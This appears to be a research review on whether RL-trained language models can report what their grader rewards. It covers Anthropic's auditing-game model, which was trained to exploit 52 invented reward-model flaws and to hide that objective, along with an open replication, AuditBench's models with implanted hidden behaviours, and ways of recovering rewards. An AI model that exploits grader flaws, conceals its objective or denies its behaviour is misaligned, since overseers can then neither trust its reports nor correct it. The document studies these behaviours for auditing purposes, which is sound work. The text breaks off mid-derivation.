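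The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Rule | Familiar trait? | Features named in the question? | Training | Accurate report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take risks | Yes | No | Risk-seeking decisions | Yes |
| Five weights, GPT-4o | No | Yes | Choices by 100 agents | Partly |
| Five weights, Qwen3 32B at step 1,000 | No | Yes | Choices by 100 characters | No |
| Five weights, Qwen3 32B at step 3,000 | No | Yes | Choices by the same 100 characters | Yes |
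| Avoid five ingredients | Perhaps | No | Recipes for hundreds of dishes | No |
| Win the grid game | No | No | One game, with ten wordings of the prompt | No |

A model may more easily report a learned rule that fits a character trait it already has a word for. For example, training on risky choices could strengthen an existing concept of being risk-seeking, which then affects both what the model chooses and how it describes itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. Training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest version of a common add-on for fine-tuning, was enough to produce accurate self-descriptions. A steering vector, which is a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect on behaviour. But different tasks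 had separate representations, so a model that describes one learned behaviour accurately may not do so for another.

No comparable concept exists for moving from a hot square. But the random weights show that a familiar trait isn't necessary, since few people have a word for someone who likes low ceilings and dislikes daylight. It may have helped that preferences are a familiar kind of fact about a person. If so, the river assistant might find it easier to report that it likes rivers than that its grader rewards mentioning them. An experimenter should therefore check that a good answer about the assistant's preferences isn't being used in place of an answer about its grader.

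Naming the features in the question probably helps too. Plunkett and colleagues' models only had to give a number for each of five attributes, whereas Agarwal's had to name the banned ingredients without a list. But naming the features isn't enough, because the Qwen3 model got the same type of question at both stages of training and answered it well only at the later one. A fair test would ask one trained policy an open question first and then, in a new conversation, a question with a list of features that includes decoys.

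The evidence that varied training helps is weaker. The successful experiments with random weights did cover 100 kinds of choice, while the grid-game models trained on only one game. However, both saved copies of Qwen3 had trained on the same 100 characters, and their reports differed because one had trained for longer. To test variety itself, an experimenter could train one policy on travel questions alone and another on an equal number of questions from many subjects, give both the same river bonus, and compare their reports.

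Longer training may also help less with rewards than with examples. Every example still shows the right choice, but the assistant learns little about rivers from GRPO's comparisons once nearly every answer mentions one. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model could keep some answers without rivers in each group, so the assistant would keep learning from the difference. The experimenter could then train it for long enough to see whether its reports eventually came to match its behaviour, as the Qwen3 model's did.

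## What do models taught about flaws in a reward model show?

Unlike the travel assistant, Anthropic's model read about a grader's flaws before any grader rewarded it for exploiting them. The experiment shows that a model can learn a long list of flaws from text, answer questions about them and act on them. It does not show that a model learns anything about its grader from the scores it receives.

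### Half a million documents about a study that never happened

Anthropic made up 52 flaws. Many concerned programming, such as rewarding Python code whose variable names break the usual style. Others applied to a particular language or topic. The fictional reward models gave high scores to Portuguese answers full of exclamation marks, travel advice that told people to stick to bottled water, and answers that put a country's population in brackets after its name. As Anthropic points out, the only link between these behaviours is that the model has learned that reward models score them highly, so a model could hardly guess one flaw from another.

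Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote 522,670 documents set in a world where Oxford researchers had discovered the flaws in 2024. For each document, it received one fact about a flaw, chose a type of text, such as a company memo or a webinar transcript, and came up with an idea for the document. The background story stressed that users didn't prefer the features that the reward models scored highly. Anthropic trained a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for one pass through all the documents.

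The documents raised the average probability that the model gave to correct quiz answers from 42% to 90%. Of the quiz's 67 questions, 29 were about the flaws and 17 were about background, such as the date of the Oxford study. The other 21 asked which of two answers reward models would rate higher, for example the same Python program with two styles of variable name. Random guessing would give about 33% if the 46 questions about flaws and background each had four options.

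The model answered those 21 questions by recalling what it had read, though they closely resemble a test of grader prediction. When it took the quiz, no grader with these flaws had ever scored it, and the example question asked about the Oxford study's findings.

### Did the model act on what it had read?

Anthropic next trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, leaving out five. Those five were a penalty for mentioning climate change and rewards for a colour word in Spanish answers, compliments in Chinese answers, extra verses about the task after a poem, and advice to call 911 in discussions of law.

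The supervised stage started with about 98,000 answers by the document-trained model. Anthropic removed those that involved a left-out flaw or admitted to aiming to please a reward model, which left about 74,000. In the reinforcement learning stage, the grader rewarded the 47 flaws and ignored the other five. One of the 47 was a heavy penalty for admitting that training flaws affect a model's behaviour, which taught the model to hide its objective.

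Anthropic measured how often the model exploited a flaw in answers where it could have done so. The margins of error are 2 to 4 percentage points.

| Stage | 47 rewarded flaws | 5 unrewarded flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised training | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates aren't zero because some recipes, for example, contain chocolate anyway. The documents alone barely changed the model's behaviour, partly because Anthropic had put a marker before each one so that the model wouldn't produce similar texts unprompted. Without the marker, the documents did increase exploitation.

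Surprisingly, exploitation of the unrewarded flaws rose by 28 points (last column), twice the rise for the rewarded ones. Anthropic concludes that the model had acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly. The rate also rose when Anthropic repeated the training with other flaws left out, which makes it less likely that the average increase across these five flaws was due to only one or two of them.

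A further test used 14 preferences that weren't in the documents. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favored a particular feature, such as the word "riveting", and then answered a question about a different article. Five features were tested in both directions. For example, reward models were reported to favor bulleted lists in some articles and to penalize them in others, so a general tendency to use lists couldn't explain success on both. Other versions of the articles attributed the same preferences to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. Before the supervised stage, the model followed reward models' preferences about as often as those of the other groups. Afterwards it followed reward models' preferences more often than the other groups', so it hadn't just become more likely to follow any preference it read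 about.

Anthropic also repeated the later training on a model that had never read the documents. Its use of the five unrewarded flaws rose only from 17% to 20%, and it fell with the other two choices of left-out flaws. Most of the generalisation therefore depended on the documents. But this model also learned the rewarded flaws less well, so the documents seem to have made later training more effective in general.

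Anthropic had found a few supervised training examples that used the flaws meant to be left out. A model that had read the documents might have learned more from these examples than one that hadn't. To check, Anthropic took another model trained on the documents and gave it only reinforcement learning. Its use of the unrewarded flaws still rose, so the supervised examples can't have been necessary. However, the grader may sometimes have rewarded an answer that combined an unrewarded flaw with a rewarded one.

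The evidence for a general aim is good, but the model may instead be imitating the AI systems in the documents. The documents described both reward models with these flaws and AI systems exploiting them. One reported that AI coding tools kept suggesting the variable names that reward models preferred. Training a model on 47 of these behaviours might bring out the other five even if the model isn't aiming for a high score. The test with news articles makes this less likely, because it compared reward models with other groups. However, the model without documents also came to favour reward models' preferences somewhat in that test, and Anthropic can't explain why.

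In a blind audit, Anthropic asked four teams to work out why the model behaved oddly, without telling them how it had trained the model. The three teams with access to the training data found the documents and identified the cause. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did neither.

### What the list of 52 flaws can't show

When Anthropic asked the finished model about the Oxford study, it could list all 52 flaws. None of the models that learned a rule from examples or scores reported nearly as much. The list perfectly describes the reward models in the documents, but it includes five flaws that the model's own grader ignored, so those five are false alarms when the list is used to predict that grader.

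Those five flaws are the most informative items on the list because a model that relied on the documents would include them, while one that had learned from its scores which flaws its grader rewarded would omit them or list them with less confidence. Anthropic asked about the study, not the grader, so the model may have been able to tell which flaws its grader rewarded even if its answer didn't show this.

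The model exploited the unrewarded flaws at least as often as the rewarded ones, so its behaviour gives no sign that it could tell them apart. This is weak evidence, because some flaws are easier to exploit than others. Adding a colour word to a Spanish answer, for example, is easier than restructuring a program. The model may also have learned little about individual flaws from its scores, because reinforcement learning lasted only 100 steps and some flaws, such as one that concerned Kotlin code, probably came up very rarely.

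In a forum discussion of the work, Samuel Marks of Anthropic acknowledged that the documents may have made the model more likely to be able to state the reason for its behaviour. The model has read many sentences that explain why it would put chocolate in sushi, whereas the river assistant would have read none about its river bonus.

### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They used the same documents but replaced the supervised and reinforcement learning stages with DPO.

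For each prompt, the document-trained model wrote six answers, four of them under instructions to maximise its reward model score. A judging model listed the flaws each answer could have exploited and those it did, and the reward was the number of flaws that appeared on both lists. The researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring ones. They again left out five flaws and removed every answer to which any of them applied.

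A further test covered five rewarded and five unrewarded flaws, with 100 questions for each. The questions made exploiting the flaw look clearly out of place. For example, a question testing the reward model's preference for responses that ask about a user's favourite sports teams might ask for the diameter of a basketball. DPO increased exploitation of both the rewarded and the unrewarded flaws, and later training to hide the objective didn't reduce it.

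The result depended on the training method. When the researchers used only supervised training on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the rewarded flaws more but the unrewarded ones less than it had after training on the documents alone. They suspect their filter missed some answers in which an unrewarded flaw could have applied but didn't appear. A model that imitates such answers learns to leave the flaw out. DPO avoids this because both answers in a pair usually lack the flaw, so the model learns nothing about it from comparing them. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, supervised training raised exploitation of the unrewarded flaws from 20% to 34%.

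The test with news articles didn't clearly replicate. During training, the gap between following reward models' preferences and following other groups' preferences grew by 11 percentage points in Anthropic's model. In the Llama version it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. This is a significant weakness because that test is the best one for distinguishing a model that aims to please graders from one that has learned a set of habits. The difference between the two results could come from the starting model or from DPO.

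One reply from the replicated model shows how it used the documents. Before the researchers trained it to hide its objective, a questioner asked it why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds. The model blamed a bias in the reward models used in its training and cited the Oxford study. Its training had indeed rewarded this habit, but the study it cited doesn't exist. It also described the habit as common among AI language models, so it may have been applying general beliefs about AI to itself.

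### A known behaviour is not a known reward

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection of models for testing ways to find hidden behaviours. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 behaviours. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on.

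For each behaviour, the researchers trained two models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They trained two others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using a different method for each model in a pair. With 14 behaviours, this gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

Before this last step, models trained on conversations admitted to their behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, compared with about 51% for models trained on documents. Sheshadri and colleagues consider even the 9% a surprising sign of introspection. The gap supports Marks's suspicion that reading a description of a behaviour makes it much easier to report. But the gap doesn't measure self-knowledge alone, because a document-trained model can repeat phrases it has read, and the two kinds of model may differ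 in how strongly they show the behaviour.

The documents alone also produced the behaviour when the model played PRISM-4. This makes the alternative explanation of Anthropic's result more plausible, since reading about what AI systems do can evidently change a model's behaviour even when no grader rewards it. However, the AuditBench documents described one named assistant, and the instructions identified the model as that assistant.

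These models can't be used to test grader prediction, because no scoring rule taught them their behaviours. Even the two behaviours that sound as though they involve a scoring rule were learned from conversations or documents. "Hardcode Test Cases" models write programs that only return the expected answers to known tests, and "Reward Wireheading" models leave loopholes in the reward functions they write. If an experimenter asked these models which of two answers their grader would prefer, there would be no correct answer to check against.

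| Models | Known scoring rule | What an experimenter could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | 47 flaws rewarded, 5 ignored | Predictions about the grader, and reports of behaviour |
| The open replication | Number of exploited flaws, used to choose the better answers | Predictions of which answer training favoured, and reports of behaviour |
| AuditBench | None for the 14 behaviours | Reports of behaviour only |

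AuditBench is a partial exception. Half of its models learned to hide their behaviour by training on examples labelled good or bad, with admissions labelled bad. An experimenter could ask those models whether their training favoured admitting or denying the behaviour, but this would test only one preference, and an easy one to guess.

AuditBench is suited to testing whether models can describe their own behaviour. *WaXup* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to do this, used AuditBench's 56 smaller models, based on Qwen3 14B. A judging model decided whether each self-description identified the implanted behaviour. Success on this test shows that a model can report what it does, but not that it can predict what a grader would reward.

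Even when the reward is known, the experimenter has to ask about the grader rather than about the model's behaviour. With the *Introspection Adapters* add-on, the replicated model described 16 behaviours, including a flaw that training had never rewarded. Its description of that behaviour was correct, but would be wrong as a prediction about the grader.

### A proposal for separating text from scores

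An experimenter could find out whether a model's predictions come from text or from scores by varying the two independently. No published study appears to have tried the design proposed below.

The experimenter would choose 40 arbitrary features, such as an unusual word or a particular way of writing dates, and randomly assign ten to each of four groups:

| | Grader rewards the feature | Grader ignores the feature |
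|---|---|---|
| Documents say graders reward it | 10 features | 10 features |
| Documents don't mention it | 10 features | 10 features |

The policy would read the documents, then train with reinforcement learning on a quality score plus a bonus for the rewarded features. Once its behaviour showed that it had learned the bonuses, the experimenter would show it pairs of answers that differ only in one feature and ask which one its training grader would score higher. Each pair would appear in both orders and in a fresh context window.

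When the grader ignores a feature, the answers with and without it score the same, so a policy that can predict its grader's scores should pick the answer with the feature about half the time. The invented figures below show how often three policies might pick it.

| Source of the policy's predictions | Described and rewarded | Described only | Rewarded only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
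| Scores alone | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Mostly text, with some help from scores | 95% | 80% | 60% | 50% |

All three policies do well on features that the documents describe and the grader rewards, so a test with only those features couldn't distinguish them. The documents don't mention the features in the last two columns, so the ten-point gap between those columns in the bottom row measures what that policy learned from the scores alone.

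The experimenter would need nearly 400 independent pairs in each group to distinguish 60% from 50%. Pairs that test the same feature aren't fully independent, so adding features would help more than adding pairs per feature.

The design needs two safeguards besides the usual checks for habit and a warm-up that includes all 40 features at equal rates. Any model may favor some features, so training four policies and moving each feature to a different group every time would even this out. If the documents prove right about ten features, the policy may also treat them as correct about the other ten, so at least one more policy should train without any documents.

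A policy might also identify the rewarded features only because they look odd. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary Llama model, which had never read Anthropic's documents, flagged 46.1% of the answers that exploited the flaws and only 1.7% of the clean ones. So an outside reader can often tell that something is odd about an answer. A policy that had learned only that its grader likes odd additions would do well on all the rewarded features. But it would also wrongly pick odd features that the grader ignores, so the design needs to include those too.

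Anthropic's runs already provide data for parts of the grid, but the data are exploitation rates instead of predictions. In the top row, the main model's rate was 37% for the 47 flaws that were both described and rewarded, and 45% for the five that were only described. In the bottom row, the model trained without documents learned the 47 rewarded flaws relatively poorly and used the five unrewarded ones 20% of the time.

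Another problem with the bottom row is that the model without documents could have learned the flaws from examples, because it still went through supervised training on answers that exploited them. Anthropic also tried reinforcement learning with neither documents nor supervised training, which is the closest match to the river assistant's situation. That model learned poorly overall, so asking it about its grader would have told the experimenters very little.

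*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) combined training on documents with rewards to measure whether models became misaligned, not whether they could predict their scores. It trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour, then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests the model could cheat. It also trained control models on a version of the problems without the loopholes. This control resembles the unrewarded column of the grid, but the instructions included hints about the loopholes.

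An experimenter could start with the open replication, which would fill the top row of the grid without any new training. Its developers have released weights from each stage of training, and their page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, auditing-agents, includes a preference dataset with about 63,300 entries. The experimenter would show the same matched pairs to the model saved after training on the documents and to the one saved after DPO. If DPO taught the model about its grader, the later copy should separate the rewarded flaws from the unrewarded ones better than the earlier copy does.

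Filling in the bottom row would take one more training run, with DPO on the original Llama model, the same preference pairs and no documents. Because the pairs already contain the contrasts, the model wouldn't have to discover the flaws by chance. But with only five unrewarded flaws, a single popular one could decide the result, so the experimenter would need to repeat the training with other flaws left out.

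## Can the hidden reward be recovered without asking the model?

If the river assistant answers questions about its grader badly, an experimenter can't tell from those answers whether the model lacks the information or the assistant just didn't report it. The experimenter can also look for the information in how training changed the probabilities of different answers, in the model's internal activity, or in what the model writes after training.

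These methods also provide a baseline for self-prediction. Suppose a calculation from the model's probabilities picks the higher-scoring answer in 80% of disagreement pairs, and the assistant picks it in 65%. Developers who can run the calculation would gain little by asking the assistant about such pairs. They might still ask it what to test, because the calculation only works on answers that someone has thought to compare.

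### A reward calculated from probabilities

The formula for the implicit reward follows from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, a high average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For one prompt x, the policy π should maximise

E[R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

where the average is over the policy's own answers y. Now take the starting model's probability for each answer and multiply it by exp(R/β), so that higher-scoring answers gain more:

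π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref · exp(R/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Putting this expression for R back into the goal turns it into

β log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. D_KL is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* is the optimal policy. If training reaches π*, β times the change in an answer's log-probability equals the answer's reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

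Suppose β is 2 and the travel assistant can give only two answers to a prompt, a plain plan that scores 6 and a Danube plan that scores 8.

| | Plain plan | Danube plan |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 8 |
| Probability before training | 80% | 20% |
| Probability after training | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| β log(after / before) | −0.59 | +1.41 |

The values in the last row differ by 2, the river bonus. To recover the scores themselves, the experimenter would have to add β log Z(x), here about 6.59, but calculating Z(x) requires the scores. As with the model's own predictions, only comparisons between answers to the same prompt are meaningful.

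Even after training, the assistant gives the plain plan more often, so its current probabilities alone would suggest the wrong ranking. To see which answer training favoured, the experimenter also needs the starting model.

### When does the calculation fail?

The formula assumes that training has reached its optimum, but many runs probably stop well before that. In GRPO, the advantage takes the place of R. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes a typical set-up with β at 0.04. At that value, if one answer scores a standard deviation above another, training to the optimum would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by e^(1/0.04), or about 72 billion.

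Stopping training early can change the ranking by log ratio, because it doesn't necessarily shrink every ratio by the same factor. A policy can learn equally valuable features at very different times. In the CHERRL runs on medical questions, policies learned blessings hundreds of steps before self-praise, although both bonuses were the same size. An implicit reward calculated in between would probably have shown the bonus for blessings but not the one for self-praise.

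The size of the log ratio also depends on the training method. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), one method produced an average log ratio of 6.0 and another 19.2, each measured on its own training samples against the same starting model. Comparing log ratios from differently trained policies as if they were grader scores would therefore be a mistake.

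Some developers leave out the penalty, as *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) does in its GRPO runs. The formula then doesn't apply, because the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answers. The log ratio still shows which answers training made more likely, but its size has no fixed relation to the score.

Another problem is that the policy never produces some answers during training. If it never wrote about canals, the log ratio of a canal answer reflects only side effects of what it learned from other answers.

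A control twin trained with a random bonus could remove some of these side effects. If both policies reach the optimum with the same β, subtracting one implicit reward from the other cancels the starting model and the quality score:

β log(π_river / π_twin) = river bonus + a term that depends only on the prompt

In practice the cancellation would be approximate, but it should also remove most of what the two runs have in common, such as less varied answers.

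Even an implicit reward that matched the grader's scores perfectly would show only that the scores changed the model, not that the assistant knows it had a grader. A habit of mentioning rivers would raise the probability of river answers just as much as that knowledge would.

### Wording and meaning

An implicit reward can also depend too much on an answer's exact words. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones. An explicit reward model has an extra output layer that turns the language model's internal representation of an answer into a score. An implicit one scores the answer with β log(π/π_ref), the quantity that DPO trains. Both kinds had the same starting models, preference pairs and training objective.

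In one experiment, prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers used four phrasings of agreement, and the rejected answers used four phrasings of disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

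Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. A language model's probabilities for the next word must add up to 1, so making one way of agreeing more probable takes probability away from other words that would fit in the same place, including other ways of agreeing.

The effect was smaller but still clear in more realistic tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

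| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | More of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | More of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

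The third row is an exception, because the implicit models did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

They also tested whether the gap arises because an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained one on pairs of routes through a network, where only the preferred route visited every point once and returned to its start. It ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but couldn't write a single correct route. A model's probabilities can therefore rank answers it never produces, if its training included answers of that kind. DPO can train on such answers, whereas GRPO uses only what the policy writes itself.

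For the river assistant, these results mean that if the implicit reward fails to recover a feature, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the information. If training mostly reinforced the word "Danube", the implicit reward might be no higher for "the waterway through Vienna", even if the assistant would connect the two when asked. Razin and colleagues trained on preference pairs, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in a policy trained on scores. To find out, an experimenter should include several wordings of each feature.

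### Does every language model contain a reward?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a much broader claim, that anyone can read a reward from the probabilities of any model that learned by predicting the next word. For a complete answer, their reward is

α log π(y|x) + V(x)

where α is a fixed scale and V(x) depends only on the prompt. They don't subtract the starting model's log-probability. Their proof treats the training text as the work of an expert who favours high-reward answers but also keeps some variety. Under that assumption, an answer that the expert writes often must have a high reward, and a model that predicts the expert well assigns it a high probability.

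The method was tested on RM-Bench, a collection of answer pairs for evaluating reward models. Using the probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with no further training, it picked the better answer 70.2% of the time on average, while the best of four trained reward models reached 70.1%. On the hardest pairs, the method scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing, and the four trained models scored from 38% to 56%.

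The recovered reward also changes with the instructions in the prompt. On pairs that reflected academics' preferences, the method was right 76.9% of the time with instructions written for academic work and 30.4% of the time with instructions written for entertainment. So one model can yield several conflicting rewards, and none of them may match the reward its grader used.

Li and colleagues' formula is useful for judging answers in general but unsuitable for recovering a hidden reward, because it measures everything that made an answer likely, including the text the model was trained on before it had a grader. In the two-plan example, the trained assistant gives the plain plan a probability of 59.5%, so the formula ranks that plan first, although the grader prefers the Danube plan. The formula would work better as a control. If the starting model's probabilities predict the grader's rankings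 as well as the change in probabilities does, the prediction doesn't depend on the reward training.

### Looking for the reward in internal activity

An early attempt to find a known reward inside a model shows why such controls matter. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used PPO to train three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a lexicon in which people had rated words from −4 to +4:

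reward = clip(sum of word ratings / 5, −10, +10)

The clip function keeps the reward between −10 and +10, because training collapsed without limits.

The researchers then recorded activity in the five layers that training had changed most. They used sets of sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They measured the distance between the activity for "great" and "okay", did the same for "awful" and "okay", and gave the second distance a minus sign. They trained a probe, a simple regression, to predict these signed distances from the activity, and compared its predictions with the lexicon's ratings.

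The agreement was very weak, with Kendall's τ of 0.042, 0.093 and 0.023 for the three models. The highest value means that about 55% of word pairs were in the right order, and the other two were indistinguishable from chance.

The probes did better at telling positive words from negative ones, giving the right sign to 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words. But the researchers had put the sign into the training labels, so a probe could learn it from any model whose activity distinguishes praise from criticism. These figures are also hard to reconcile with a τ below 0.1. If half the words were positive, the best model's sign accuracy would give a τ of about 0.36 even if the probe ordered words of the same sign at random. The researchers may have used different words for the two measurements.

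Marks and colleagues also report accuracies of at least 99.8% on a simpler task. They used DPO to train some models to be helpful and harmless and others to be toxic, then trained probes to classify the models' activity as positive or negative. Another language model had rewritten the texts to be harmless or harmful. For the helpful models, the researchers labeled harmless rewrites positive and harmful ones negative, and they swapped the labels for the toxic models.

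These accuracies probably don't depend on the reward. In both cases the probe only had to separate harmful text from harmless text. It would have scored just as well if the researchers hadn't swapped the labels for the toxic models, so its accuracy can't show which kind of text training had favoured.

The probes would probably have done about as well on a model without the reward training, because ordinary language models already represent the difference between an insult and a polite reply. The researchers did not run the probes on the starting models, and their only baseline was a regression with random weights.

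A fairer test would evaluate the probe on features that its training labels don't cover. An experimenter could make a grader's scores depend on 40 arbitrary features, train a probe to predict the scores of answers that contain only the first 20, and test it on the other 20. If the probe ranked the held-out features correctly in the policy but not in its control twin, the policy's activity would contain information about the reward that wasn't in the labels.

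### Working back from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. It can work from a language model's outputs alone, without access to its probabilities or internal activity.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, first tried this with a word-list reward. A 70-million-parameter model completed sentences of the form "The [person or thing] is [adjective]". The grader gave about +0.5 for an adjective on a non-toxic list and about −0.5 for one on a toxic list. Before training on this reward, 151 of 500 completions used a toxic adjective, and afterwards none did.

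The researchers then trained a new reward function to score the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the earlier model's toxic ones. Its τ with the true reward was 0.40, which means it ordered about 70% of pairs correctly. But the researchers had selected the training pairs by toxicity, which required already knowing what the grader rewarded.

They next used a toxicity classifier as the grader for models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The recovered rewards matched human toxicity labels up to about 85% of the time, more often than the original grader did. A faithful copy of the grader should also reproduce its mistakes, so the recovered reward apparently reflected toxicity in general.

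The recovered reward looks much less impressive when compared directly with the grader. For the 410-million-parameter model, it agreed with the grader on 72.0% of test sentences. In another run, reinforcement learning had barely changed the smaller model, and the recovered reward classified every sentence as non-toxic. It still agreed with the grader 64.2% of the time, because the grader classified most sentences as non-toxic. The successful recovery was therefore only about eight percentage points better than labeling every sentence non-toxic.

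The method also had no unique solution. The reward function was saved after each of 60 rounds of training, and eight of the saved versions classified toxicity about equally well but assigned very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. This is a weakness for recovering one particular grader, because the outputs can't be used to tell which version is right. Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength, since the versions could represent different human preferences.

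Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, trained Llama-2-7B against each of five known reward models. For each prompt, they took one answer from the trained policy and four from the starting model, rather than choosing pairs by the property they hoped to find. They then trained a separate network to pick out the policy's answer. If the policy has reached the optimum π*, the score that best separates the two sources is the reward divided by β, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Neither β nor that term changes the ranking of answers to the same prompt, so the network can recover the reward's ranking without seeing any rewards or probabilities.

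The network put 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs in the same order as the known reward model. The Spearman correlation between their rankings was 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the lowest value, but the detailed results show it as the highest.) The researchers also trained new policies on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' answers to the original policies' answers in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so the two were nearly indistinguishable.

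This is the strongest evidence so far that an outsider can recover much of a reward from behaviour. But the five reward models all score broadly the same thing, helpfulness or safety, so reinforcement learning against any of them should improve answers in similar ways. A network that learned only to score general answer quality might therefore match all five fairly well. Beigi and colleagues don't report how well an ordinary judge of quality would match the reward models, or how well the reward recovered from one policy matches the other four reward models.

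The second comparison would require no new training. It would correlate each of the five recovered rewards with each of the five known ones, giving 25 correlations. If the five matching pairs averaged 0.87 and the other 20 averaged 0.84, nearly all of the success would come from shared quality. If the other 20 averaged 0.50, the method would have recovered something specific to each grader. A planted quirk would provide a sharper test, because the experimenter could check the recovered reward on disagreement pairs.

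The method needs much more data than asking the model a few hundred questions. The main experiments used 50,000 sets of answers, and accuracy fell from 87.8% to 80.2% with 5,000. Asking the policy might therefore still be more practical, even if its predictions were somewhat less accurate.

Beigi and colleagues also tried to turn the recovered reward into a list of quirks, which is closer to what developers want. They split the network's score into many features and looked for those that contributed unusually much to answers known to exploit the grader. For a grader that favoured long answers, they flagged 22 features and grouped them under wordiness, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. But the method needs about 100 to 500 examples of exploitation, and a developer who can collect those already suspects the quirk. To find an unsuspected river bonus, someone would have to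 read through all the features with large weights and notice that one responds to rivers.

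## When a model predicts badly, does it lack the knowledge or withhold it?

An experimenter shows the travel assistant pairs of equally good answers that differ only in whether they mention a river, and asks which one its grader would score higher. The assistant picks the river answer 52% of the time, barely better than chance. It may never have learned what the grader rewards. It may have learned this, but in a form it can't use to answer a question. Or it may be able to answer correctly but not do so, for example because part of its training penalised talk about graders.

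Earlier experiments probably include both a model that lacked the knowledge and one that withheld it. In two of the CHERRL runs, the policy never collected its planted bonus, so it probably had nothing to report. The largest Qwen3 model with random weights chose well after 1,000 training steps but reported its weights badly, although nobody had trained it to hide them. Anthropic's objective-hiding model could list the flaws it had read about but gave evasive answers about why it exploited them.

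### Which tests tell the causes apart?

The table gives the result to expect from four tests under each explanation.

| Test | Never learned | Not reached by questions | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answer probabilities, compared with a control twin | No trace of the bonus | A trace | A trace |
| Matched pairs, with the question in several forms | About 50% | About 50%, perhaps better in some forms | Anything, including far below 50% |
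| Training to admit unrelated mistakes | No change | Little change | Better predictions |
| Practice at predicting other hidden rewards | No change | Better predictions | Perhaps better predictions |

A score far below 50% is the clearest sign of withholding. If the assistant picks the wrong answer in 80% of matched pairs, it must have some information about which one is right. This only holds if the control twin scores about 50% on the same pairs, because any model might predict that graders penalize stray remarks about rivers, even without having learned the rule. A score near 50% is less informative, because an assistant that hid the rule by answering at random would score about the same as one that had never learned it.

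The probability test alone can't show whether the assistant lacks the knowledge or withholds it, because habit can produce the same result. The two kinds of training are more useful. If neither mentions rivers and the assistant's predictions about rivers still improve, the improvement must draw on something already in the assistant.

### Practice at predicting a score

The best-developed methods for training a model to predict its score come from work on confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions and state how likely each answer was to be correct. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

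R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

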